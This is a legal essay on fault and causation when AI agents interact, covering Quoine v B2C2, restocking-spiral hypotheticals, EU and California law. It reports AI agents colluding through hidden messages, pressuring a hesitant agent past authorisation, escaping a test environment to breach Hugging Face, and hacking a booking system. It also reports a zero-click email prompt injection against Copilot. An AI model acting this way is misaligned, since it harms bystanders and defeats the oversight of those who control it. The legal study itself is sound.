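Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker, a trader that constantly offers to buy and sell so that others can trade. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to make matching changes to its market-making program. The program could no longer receive prices from other exchanges, so it stopped making new offers to trade ether for bitcoin. Over the next six days, the existing offers ran out.

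On 19 April, Quoine's platform calculated that two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and a Mr Tomita, might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. By then, the best offers came from B2C2, another market maker. B2C2's program normally based its prices on other traders' offers, but too few were left, so it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether that its programmer had set in advance.

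B2C2 sold ether at about 250 times the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, it received about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

### What the programmer knew

Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because its customers had made a mistake. Under the common law of unilateral mistake, a contract fails if one side is mistaken about a basic term and the other side knows it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about these trades when the programs made them.

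A majority of the court therefore asked whether B2C2's programmer, a director named Maxime Boonen, knew or had reason to know when he wrote the program that only a mistaken trader would ever accept its offer. They also asked whether he meant to take advantage of that mistake. Boonen knew that the fallback price might appear if the market emptied, but he thought a sale at that price was unlikely and had chosen it mainly to keep the program running. The trades therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its own terms, under which completed trades were irreversible.

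The majority also considered what the programmer or operator learned later, up to the moment of the trade. If Boonen had discovered the fault on Quoine's exchange and let his program run to exploit it, his earlier innocence would not have protected B2C2.

Jonathan Mance, one of the five judges, dissented. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and his test was what a person would have thought on learning of the trades and the circumstances. B2C2's staff had seen at once that something was wrong, and the next morning they sent Quoine a message that began "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades, since nobody else had yet relied on them.

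The majority's approach suits programs like Boonen's, which always produce the same output from the same input. An agent built on a language model may respond differently each time, so its programmer's intentions reveal less about why it made a particular offer. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count in that case. Mance's test avoids the problem because it is based on the result. It works well for a price 250 times too high, but less well for a result that is only unusual.

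A's last order in the restocking spiral, for about 3,800 cases, shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose A asks its supplier to cancel the order and the supplier refuses. Under the majority's approach, A would probably have to pay unless someone at the supplier had planned to exploit such mistakes or had noticed this one. Under Mance's approach, A could argue that anyone would have recognised the order as an error. The supplier could reply that wholesalers sometimes place large orders and that no computer had broken down.

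The case concerned contracts, so the court did not have to decide whether Quoine or B2C2 had been negligent. Still, the majority looked for knowledge in what people did and knew before the machines acted, which is also where Chatzipanagiotis would look for fault after a satellite collision.

### Tasks passed between firms

*Quoine* also raised the question of who is responsible when one firm's software acts for another. Quoine's platform bought the ether for Pulsar without contacting it. Mance thought it odd that the trial had focused on what Pulsar believed, because Quoine's computer had given the instructions. Most of the bitcoin that the platform paid out was not in Pulsar's account, so he questioned whether Quoine had any authority to spend it. The parties had not argued the point, and the court left it open.

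AI agents could make questions about fault common. Suppose a clinic's agent asks a travel firm's agent for a "flexible" ticket, meaning a refundable one. The travel firm's agent thinks it means any date will do, and buys a cheap non-refundable ticket from an airline's agent. The clinic then cancels the trip and loses $900. Each agent acted on a reasonable reading of the message it received, so the clinic may find it hard to show that any of the firms was careless.

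Agents may also act on instructions from someone with no right to give them. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a user's data even if the user clicked on nothing in the email. *The Agent Incident Registry* classes this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. If a criminal used the same trick, the criminal would plainly be at fault. It would be harder to decide whether the operator was also careless in letting its agent read emails from strangers while it had access to private data.

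### Cooperation nobody ordered

Suppose two shops use agents to set their prices. Each agent learns that when it cuts a price, the other does too, so both stop cutting. Customers pay more, although neither shop told its agent to cooperate and the agents never exchanged a message. The customers are bystanders to this interaction, and both shops gain from it.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list secret collusion between agents as a threat that is not yet widely observed. They warn that it may look just like innocent behaviour, even to someone who can read every message. A claimant with complete records might therefore still be unable to prove that two agents were colluding.

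The clearest documented case of AI agents cooperating without being told to occurred in 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they shared discoveries and divided up the work, and some set aside their own tasks to pursue what might help the group. The case involved only OpenAI's agents, not those of competing companies.

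Most of the messages were about problems that looked impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed. OpenAI believes the habit of cooperating spread from other training, in which it had allowed agents to work together.

The agents also took on each other's goals. One agent paused because its next step on another company's systems seemed unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Agents from different firms could influence each other in the same way if they do not check who is entitled to give them instructions.

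### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full abilities.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an AI agent had gained access to some internal datasets and login credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, but it still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it.

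OpenAI traced the activity to its own test on 20 July and told Hugging Face. The next day, it publicly accepted that its models were responsible. In a later update, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. One victim was a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* explains that this customer had left part of its system open to anyone on the internet. OpenAI published a full technical report in August, alongside an independent one by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

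Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*).

OpenAI's agents made each other more dangerous, but the harm to Hugging Face was mainly bystander harm. Hugging Face's own AI systems helped detect the intrusion and analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but they did not provoke the agents or add to the damage. The incident therefore resembles wreckage falling on a town more than a collision between two satellites.

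### What followed legally

Experts disagreed about how much blame belonged to the people involved. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* quotes the social scientist Hannes Cools, who objected that switching off safeguards is a human decision. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher, stressed that the models carried out the attack "all by itself, as far as we can tell". These views are compatible, because the agents chose the target during a test that people had chosen, under conditions that people had set. A court looking for fault would examine those human choices.

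Criminal law fits this case poorly because it usually depends on what a person intended. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* concludes that the American computer crime statute would probably cover the same acts by a person, though it is less clear that the statute applies when nobody directed them. The law firm also sees a possible gap in Britain's 1990 computer crime law, which predates autonomous agents, and asks whether carelessly or recklessly releasing a harmful system should be a crime.

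On 3 August, a coalition of 15 American states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier warning signs and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

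OpenAI's own account partly supports the state. One of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not know about the messages. In a negligence claim, the team's discovery would be useful evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the danger.

California argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, meaning that they endanger the public at large, and that they break the state's unfair competition law. It did not sue for negligence. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants a court order to change those practices, penalties of $2,500 per violation, and the return of money that people and organisations lost. The case may therefore produce rules for testing AI agents without deciding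 what OpenAI would owe Hugging Face in tort.

Under a rule like the Liability Convention's for damage on the ground, Hugging Face would need to prove only that it suffered damage and what caused it. OpenAI has already accepted that its models were responsible.

### Three tests

The comparison with space is only an analogy, but it is useful to sort these cases by whether the victim joined the activity, whether the two sides imposed similar risks on each other, and whether the victim could have taken precautions. These are the main reasons for treating bystanders differently from fellow operators.

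| Who suffered the loss | Joined the activity? | Reciprocal risk? | Able to take care? | Closest match in space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes, perhaps without knowing about each other | Roughly | Yes, by limiting their own agents | Collision in orbit |
| C, the pharmacy | No | No | A little, by keeping reserve stock | Damage on the ground |
| A high-frequency trader in the flash crash | Yes | Roughly | Yes, by limiting its own program | Collision in orbit |
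| A saver whose pension fund sold shares in the crash | Only through the fund | No | Hardly | Between the two |
| Pulsar, before Quoine cancelled the trades | Yes, by trading with borrowed ether | Partly | Partly, by borrowing less | Between the two, but nearer to orbit |
| Shoppers who pay more because pricing agents cooperate | Only as customers | No | A little, by shopping elsewhere | Damage on the ground |
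| Hugging Face | No | No | Yes, by securing its systems | Damage on the ground |

Hugging Face counts as a bystander even though it works with AI. A victim is a bystander if its own systems took no part in the interaction that caused the harm. C would still be a bystander to the restocking spiral if it had a chatbot on its website. The Convention treats countries with space programmes the same way. The United States has thousands of satellites in orbit, but France would still be absolutely liable if a French rocket stage fell on a farm in Ohio.

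Unlike a farmer under a falling rocket stage, Hugging Face could do a lot to protect itself, and it has since fixed the weaknesses in its systems and improved its alerts. A defence based on the victim's carelessness therefore matters more for AI agents than it does in space. Under such a defence, the Modal customer that left its system open might recover less than a company with good security.

California, however, argues in its complaint that businesses should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. That is fair for precautions that only such experiments make necessary. But a company that stores other people's data already has to guard against human hackers, so a court could reasonably expect it to take the usual precautions.

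The saver and Pulsar are harder to place because the tests give different results. The saver benefits from the stock market but has no control over how anyone trades. Pulsar chose a risky kind of trading but could not stop the platform from buying at an absurd price. Participation is probably the easiest question for a court to answer, but the answer is too simple in these two cases because taking part in a market does not mean accepting every failure of the software that runs it.

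### Where the comparison breaks down

Physical facts largely decide which of the Convention's rules applies, but software has no equivalent facts. Before deciding who was a bystander, a court would have to work out which agents took part in the interaction, and the parties would often dispute this.

Satellite operators can also find out whose satellites are near theirs. States register most satellites with the UN, and anyone can look up the paths of the larger objects. AI agents have no comparable register. Hugging Face knew that an agent had entered its systems, but not which model powered it or who ran it. Lowenstein Sandler notes that companies often keep inventories of how they use AI, but that far fewer record which of their own agents are running and what those agents may do. A could not have agreed with B in advance on whose agent should give way, because A did not know that B's agent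 was there.

The argument that operators accept the risk of collisions is weaker for AI agents than for satellites. A State that launches a satellite has usually spent years preparing, but a shopper can start an agent in a few seconds, perhaps by switching on a feature in a web browser. Suppose a concert is cancelled and 10,000 fans' agents all try to change their hotel bookings at once, driving up prices and crashing a hotel's website. Each fan is an operator, but it would be odd to treat fans like launching States. The firms that built the agents are in a much better position to foresee and prevent the problem.

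Those 10,000 agents might all come from one developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists correlated failures as a risk of systems with several agents, and agents built on the same model may well make the same mistake at the same time. The two operators are usually the natural parties to a dispute over a collision in orbit, but when agents cause harm together, the most important decision may be one that a single developer made for both sides.

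Strict liability also creates different incentives when one developer built both agents. Under mutual strict liability, A and B only swap losses, but a developer that had to compensate both firms would bear the full $100,000. At the 10% yearly risk of a spiral assumed earlier, it would have reason to adopt any precaution that cost less than $10,000 a year. The case against strict liability between operators is therefore weaker when applied to a developer that supplied both.

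AI agents often meet on a platform that someone owns, whereas nobody runs the orbits that satellites share. Quoine wrote the exchange's rules, lent money to its customers, was its main market maker and could cancel trades. It also started the cascade by forgetting to make an update. Space law has no category for a platform owner like this. Treating *Quoine* as a collision between B2C2's program and Pulsar's account would leave out the party best able to prevent the harm.

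The losses also differ in kind, because the flash crash, the trades in *Quoine* and the restocking spiral cost people only money. If lawmakers copied the Convention's definition of damage, which does not mention purely financial loss, C would probably recover nothing, however strict the rule. Hugging Face's losses are closer to Canada's clean-up costs after Cosmos 954, and it is unclear whether either would count as damage.

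Finally, no State is liable for the harm, whereas a launching State is liable for a private company's satellite even if the company has gone bankrupt. After the Hugging Face incident, American states investigated and made claims, but none took on OpenAI's liability. Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) expects legal responsibility to stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control AI systems. That may be enough when the organisation is as large as OpenAI, but not when the operator is a small firm with no insurance.

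The difference matters most across borders. California alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained access to foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. If an American satellite had fallen on the building housing those databases, the foreign government could have claimed compensation from the United States without proving fault. To recover its losses from the intrusion, it would have to find a court that could hear a claim against OpenAI and a law that covered the loss. A treaty modelled on the Convention would not help Hugging Face, which is based in New York, because American law would still govern an American company's claim.

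## What counts as careless when AI agents interact?

No treaty or special statute makes anyone pay C, the pharmacy, for the restocking spiral, so C has to show that somebody was careless. That is difficult when each agent followed its instructions. The law is hardly clearer when agents plainly misbehave. After models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems during tests, Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody was quite sure of the answer.

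### Whose care a court would judge

A court could ask whether the developer of A's agent was careless in not building in a limit on overnight orders, or whether A, the wholesaler, was careless in not setting one. It could also treat the agent like an employee and ask whether a careful buyer would have placed the same orders.

The choice can decide a case. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that a user in Australia asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The user's request was innocent, but the hack would have been a serious wrong if a person had done it.

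In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that the responsible parties are always people and organisations. A program acts on someone's behalf, as a human agent does, but has no intentions. If liability depended on intention, everyone involved might escape it. Ayres and Balkin therefore want courts to apply an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what the defendant intended.

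The law sometimes considers what a defendant was thinking, mainly to protect people's freedom. In the United States, for example, prosecutors in an online threats case must show that the speaker understood the words would frighten others. Otherwise, people might avoid lawful speech for fear of making a mistake. Ayres and Balkin argue that software has no freedom to protect and does not hold back out of fear.

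On their view, a firm should pay for what its AI agent does on its behalf, much as an employer pays for an employee's carelessness at work. It should also pay if it trained or supervised the agent carelessly. A firm that hosts a program for others to use should make it reasonably safe. In general, nobody should owe less care because they used an AI agent instead of a person.

If a human buyer at A had placed 21 increasingly large orders in one night without phoning the haulier, a court could easily call that careless. It should reach the same result if an agent placed the orders. C would then not need to find a careless manager at A. The comparison with a human is less useful for jobs that no person could do, and Chatzipanagiotis's human standard for large satellite fleets has the same weakness.

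Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to attribute intention to AI agents. They cite experiments in which agents kept pursuing goals and developed strategies, and propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an agent's conduct as intentional, without making AI systems legal persons. Their approach could matter in a fraud claim, which requires intent, but would make little difference to a negligence claim over the spiral.

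### When an agent leaves its task

Treating an agent like an employee requires deciding who its employer is. In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) would assign that role to whoever has the most power to influence the agent through monitoring, supervision and guidance. Early in an agent's development this is usually the developer, but as agents become common it will more often be the operator. If several parties share control, she would make them jointly and severally liable.

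Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, relies more on whether the agent was still doing its job. An employer usually has to pay if a delivery driver stops for coffee and then hits someone, but usually not if the driver has taken the van on holiday, which lawyers call a "frolic". Yao would treat an agent as being on a frolic if it replaced its user's goal with another. The user would then owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

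If the agent merely chose an unauthorised way to reach the user's goal, Yao would compare the user to someone who hires an independent contractor. Responsibility would depend largely on who controlled the agent's methods.

Lior thinks that AI agents cannot go on "frolics", the legal term for departures from assigned work, because they exist only to perform the tasks people give them. That looks dated now that OpenAI's agents have set aside their own tasks to help each other. But her conclusion is better for bystanders, who should not have to work out whether an agent strayed from its task to know whom to sue.

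In the restocking spiral, neither agent strayed from its task. Each new order served A's goal of keeping the shelves full, so under Yao's approach, fault would depend on who controlled the ordering. That could be A, which wrote the instructions and ran the agent, or the developer, which left the agent free to order any amount.

### A reasonable person or a reasonable developer

In an ordinary negligence case, a court would compare A with a reasonably careful person, here a competent warehouse manager who leaves a restocking agent running overnight. Such a manager may know nothing about feedback between agents, but should know that software can order too much.

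*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that because developers are experts, courts will probably hold them to a different standard, and that developers may owe a duty to members of the public as well as to customers. A reasonable developer of restocking agents should know about feedback loops, since the official findings on the 2010 flash crash described one. The developer could also test the agent against a simulated haulier that reacts to its orders, which most wholesalers could not do.

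An expert standard can also protect developers. If an industry standard becomes accepted practice, a developer can defend against a charge of recklessness by showing that it followed that standard. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that a future standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology might provide this defense.

Axios notes that negligence is harder to prove while the norms of reasonable AI safety are still emerging. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

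### Yao's "Reasonable Agent"

Yao proposes a more specific standard, the Reasonable Agent. Despite its name, it applies to developers, who would meet it by building four kinds of safeguard into their agents.

The first safeguard is a confirmation step. Before an agent takes any action that is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences, it must describe the action and get approval. Yao gives the example of a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He ended up paying almost €4,000 to attend.

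Agents must also show how certain they are and where their information comes from, so that people can judge their advice. During long tasks, agents must periodically check that they are still pursuing the user's goal. The developer or operator that controls an agent's records must keep them in a form that reveals tampering.

Some coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, already ask for permission before certain technical steps. Yao wants similar checks before steps that matter legally, such as spending a lot of money or publishing claims about someone. A court could see whether a developer had included these checks without having to judge how well the model reasoned.

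A confirmation step could have limited the spiral. If A's agent had needed approval for any order above 500 cases, it would have stopped at the ninth reaction, after ordering about 2,080 cases. Without that requirement, it ordered about 22,500 by the twentieth. But a limit on single orders would not stop an agent from placing 200 orders of 100 cases each, so the agent would also need a limit on the total number of cases it could order.

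The standard is harder to apply to B, the haulier. Every delayed delivery affects a third party, so B's agent might have to ask for approval hundreds of times a night. Staff would soon approve requests without reading them, a risk that Yao recognises.

Checking the user's goal would not have helped either, because A's agent was still trying to fill A's shelves. Showing A's staff how certain the agent was would not have been enough. B's agent needed information from A's agent. If A's agent had marked its extra orders as automatic responses to a delay, B's agent could have been designed to discount them.

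These gaps are understandable because Yao designed the standard for a person working with an agent. For agents that deal with other agents, it also needs to require, at a minimum, that developers test how an agent behaves when another system reacts to it.

### Is it enough to foresee trouble in general?

A could argue that nobody would have foreseen a loop between its agent and a stranger's scheduling software. The strength of this argument depends on how precisely a court describes the danger. Anyone can foresee that purchasing software might order too much, but hardly anyone would foresee that two particular agents would exchange orders and delays until a pharmacy ran short of medicines.

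Lior favours the more general description. She divides AI risks into misuse, malfunction and misalignment, where a system's goals differ from the ones people gave it. Particular cases of misalignment are hard to predict, but experts have warned about the general problem, and companies release their systems anyway. If courts required companies to foresee the exact failure, she argues, companies could use misalignment to escape liability altogether.

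The spiral doesn't fit neatly into any of her categories, but misalignment is the closest. A wanted enough stock to sell and told its agent to keep the shelves full. The agent followed that instruction even when doing so no longer served A's purpose.

Many scholars think AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing liability law. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) criticises them for assuming that AI is uniquely disruptive. Lior's approach gives courts a way to deal with unpredictability, but it can go too far, because foreseeability would no longer limit anyone's liability if every harm were foreseeable. As a sign that catastrophic risks are foreseeable, she cites a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources.

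Yao accepts that general foreseeability can help establish a duty of care, but argues that it does not show how to divide fault among several parties. It does not show how to divide fault between A and B, for example, because both could have foreseen that automated systems might react badly to each other.

Courts should still use the general description when deciding whether a firm had to take any care. C would still have to identify a precaution that a careful firm would have taken, so the firm would not be liable for everything.

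### What an order cap is worth

One way to decide whether a precaution was due is the Hand formula, which takes its name from the American judge Learned Hand. He set it out in 1947 in a case about a barge that broke loose. A person is careless if they leave out a precaution for which

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

In a new hypothetical, a cap on A's agent would cost $2,000 a year and reduce the yearly chance of a spiral by two percentage points. A spiral would cost A $60,000, B $40,000 and C $200,000. Whether reasonable care requires the cap depends on whose losses the court counts.

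| Losses counted | Total | Expected yearly saving | Is the $2,000 cap due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's only | $60,000 | $1,200 | No |
| A's and B's | $100,000 | $2,000 | It only breaks even |
| A's, B's and C's | $300,000 | $6,000 | Yes |

A firm that thinks only of itself will see the cap as a waste of money. Negligence law is supposed to make firms take account of harm to others, which suggests using the full $6,000.

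However, if a court leaves out C's loss because it is purely financial, the cap only breaks even. If it leaves out B's loss too, A was right not to install it. The limit on financial claims can therefore lower the standard of care as well as prevent C from suing.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that scholars disagree about the formula. It also suggests that developers might defend large risks by pointing to AI's enormous benefits, such as help in curing cancer. That defence would be poor here because the relevant cost is that of the precaution. A cap on overnight orders might lose A a few sales, but A would keep the other benefits of its agent.

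A more serious problem is that nobody knows the real probabilities, because firms have no long record of accidents between agents from which to estimate them. If the cap reduced the chance of a spiral by only half a percentage point, it would save $1,500 a year, and due care would not require it.

### When the other firm could stop the loop

Now suppose B could cap its own agent for $1,500 a year. Without any cap, the chance of a spiral is 2% a year, and either cap alone would prevent it.

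| Caps in place | Yearly cost of caps | Expected yearly loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| A's only | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| B's only | $1,500 | $0 | $1,500 |
| Both | $3,500 | $0 | $3,500 |

A isn't careless to leave out a cap if B has one, because A's cap would add nothing. If B has no cap, A's would save $6,000, so leaving it out is careless. Whether each party must add a cap therefore depends on whether the other has one.

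A may not know whether B has installed a cap. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that B has, its own cap would save an expected $3,000, so A should still install it. A can reasonably skip its cap only if it is more than two-thirds sure that B has one. B's cap is cheaper, so B would have to be more than 75% sure that A has one before skipping its own.

If neither firm installs a cap, C has a good argument that both were careless. A might reply that it expected B to take the cheaper precaution. That would be a reasonable defence if hauliers normally capped their agents. Drivers rely on a similar expectation when they go through a green light without stopping to check for cross traffic. Firms that run AI agents do not yet have settled expectations of each other.

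### California: no blaming the machine

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from blaming the harm on the system's autonomy. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the *California Tech Legislation Roundup* from EPIC, a privacy organisation.

The rule does not make these defendants automatically liable. TechNet, an industry group, warned that the bill risked imposing strict liability. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in its analysis, *AB 316* (2025), that the bill would leave the basis of liability unchanged and only remove a theoretical defence that nobody appeared to have used in California. Air Canada tried a similar defence in Canada, in effect treating its chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for a false promise of a discount, and lost.

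C would still have to prove that A was careless. A could not argue that its agent acted on its own, but the statute lets A present evidence about causation and foreseeability, so A could argue that no careful firm would have expected the agent to act as it did. The same facts could support both the barred argument and the permitted one. The committee's analysis quoted another committee's view that the bill sought to stop defendants from arguing that AI had acted unforeseeably, but the statute does not bar that argument.

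Defendants can also present evidence of other parties' fault, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. A could therefore still blame B for failing to cap B's agent. In a dispute about an interaction, that would probably help A more than blaming its own software.

### Europe: defects and connected products

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, a claim depends on a defect in the agent, not on carelessness. Member States must bring the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to products placed on the market or put into service before that date, though a substantial later modification can bring a product under the new rules.

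The most relevant rule for interactions in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) is that courts must consider the foreseeable effects of products used together. The preamble gives a smart home as an example. Suppose a heating controller and a window controller work against each other all night until a pipe freezes and floods the house. The maker of the heating controller could not defend itself simply by saying that its product worked well alone.

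Nobody chose to use A's and B's agents together. A claimant could still argue that the developer of a restocking agent should expect it to deal with hauliers' scheduling software, even if the developer cannot know whose. That seems a fair reading of the provision, but a court could instead limit it to products that the same person uses together.

According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This makes it harder for developers to rely on an agent's unpredictability. Manufacturers still have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, unless a Member State removes that defence. The defence looks weak for the spiral, because feedback between automated systems was already well known.

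The directive also gives developers a reason to act after an agent's release. If a defect was due to a missing safety update, a developer that controls the agent's updates cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arose after release. A developer that learns of spirals should therefore consider sending customers an update that adds a cap. The update would not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

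None of this helps C, because the directive covers neither claims by businesses nor purely financial losses. It also does not cover privacy breaches or discrimination on their own, or the loss of data that people use partly for work. A patient who became ill because C's medicines arrived late might have a claim, but would have to prove that a defect in one of the agents caused the illness.

C would have to rely on national law, which in many cases would again require proof of carelessness. Some members of the European Parliament want to go further. Stanciuc reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, called for a liability act that would cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act.

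### Inferring fault from what happened

Claimants often cannot explain why an AI model did what it did. Abraham and Sharkey write that this "black-box" problem has defeated some scholars altogether and led others to deal with AI harms piece by piece.

Lior told Axios that courts "need not always pierce the black box to assign liability". If an autonomous car runs a red light, she said, a court may reasonably infer fault from the circumstances, without detailed access to the car's data.

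This reply is persuasive when the conduct is clearly wrong. If the Australian agent did hack the booking system, a court could see that something had gone wrong without examining the model. It would still have to decide whether the user, the developer or both should be held responsible.

The spiral is a harder case. A's last order was about 38 times as large as its first, which suggests that nobody had set a sensible limit. But a court can infer fault from running a red light because a specific rule already forbids it, and no law limits how many cases a wholesaler may order in a night. B's conduct looks even more ordinary, because hauliers delay deliveries all the time.

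### Rules of conduct for agents

*Liability Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (Epstein, 2020) distinguishes the rules of the road, which govern how people drive, from liability rules, which determine who pays when someone breaks them. Epstein argues that new technology should change the rules of the road but not the liability rules. When cars replaced horses, roads needed lanes and stoplights, but the basic law of liability stayed much the same.

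Planners should design the rules of the road so that driver error causes no crashes if everyone complies. After an accident between strangers, a court can then ask whether each party followed the rules, rather than estimate the cost and benefit of every precaution, as it would under the Hand formula.

A similar rule for AI agents might let an agent order the same product three times in one night and then require it to wait for a person's approval. Under that rule, A's agent would have stopped after orders of 100, 120 and 144 cases, or 364 in total. If it had continued, C could have proved a breach by counting the orders.

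A legal rule could also specify which firm needs a cap. If it required hauliers to cap their scheduling agents, B would spend $1,500 and A could save $2,000. The right-of-way agreement between NASA and SpaceX is similar, in that only one satellite moves. But the legal rule would apply to every haulier, so A could rely on it without knowing that B's agent existed.

Rules for agents need to be tested with many agents following them at once. If every agent had to wait exactly one hour after a failed booking, thousands that failed at the same moment would return together and overload the website again. Giving each agent a different waiting time would work better, even though a fixed one-hour wait looks just as careful for a single agent.

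*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes designing agents to obey human laws. Such an agent should refuse to hack a booking system, but it could still join the spiral, because ordering stock and delaying deliveries are legal. If the law limited repeated orders, the agent could apply the limit itself, so the rule would help to prevent the harm as well as to judge it afterwards.

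It is less clear how much protection a firm should get for following the rules. Rachum-Twaig (2020) proposes rules for AI-based robots that would supplement existing liability law as "quasi-safe harbours". A safe harbour protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions. Firms would know what they have to do, but a weak rule could protect a firm that knowingly caused harm.

Courts would do better to treat a breach as strong evidence of carelessness, and compliance as good but not conclusive evidence of care. If A's staff had watched the orders grow all night and done nothing because each one was within the limit, a court should still be able to find them careless.

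Even good rules will not prevent every accident. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk agents pose to third parties. If A and B followed every rule and a spiral happened anyway, neither would be at fault and C would bear the $200,000 loss.

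## Can anyone reconstruct which agent caused the harm?

Even if a court decides that A, the wholesaler, was careless not to cap its agent's orders, C, the pharmacy, must still show that the missing cap caused its loss. To decide that, the court needs both a definition of "cause" that works when systems react to each other and evidence of what each system did. People who agree on every event of the night may still disagree about which agent caused the backlog, and even a clear definition can't be applied if nobody kept records.

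### The but-for test

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, under which an act is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. In the restocking spiral, only A's agent turned late deliveries into bigger orders, and only the agent of B, the haulier, turned bigger orders into late deliveries. Removing either agent would have prevented the backlog, so both are causes, and the test does not distinguish between them. The same is true of the missing caps, since a cap on either agent would have stopped the loop.

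This helps C, because a claimant only has to show that a firm's carelessness was a cause of the harm, not the only one. It helps A and B less, since each wants to blame the other.

In other cases the but-for test identifies no cause. Suppose three wholesalers, D, E and F, use the same haulier, whose vans have room for 150 extra cases. One night each wholesaler's agent orders 100 extra cases, and the 300 cases create a backlog. Without any one of these orders, there would still have been 200 extra cases and a backlog. Each wholesaler can therefore argue that its own order made no difference, and under the test none of the three orders caused the backlog, although together they did.

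### Better tests for several causes

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré suggested a way around this problem, and the legal scholar Richard Wright developed it in the 1980s. In Wright's version, an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. D's order, E's order and the limited space in the vans were enough to create a backlog. Without D's order, the other two conditions would not have been enough, because E's 100 cases would have fitted in the vans. D's order is therefore a cause, and the same reasoning applies to E's and F's.

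The American Law Institute's third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, reaches the same result in a similar example. Three people carelessly lean on a parked car, and it rolls off a mountain. Any two could have moved it, and the Restatement treats all three as causes.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl use equations to define what they call actual causation. Let D, E and F each equal 1 if that firm's agent placed its extra order and 0 if it did not. Then

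backlog = 1 if D + E + F ≥ 2, and 0 otherwise

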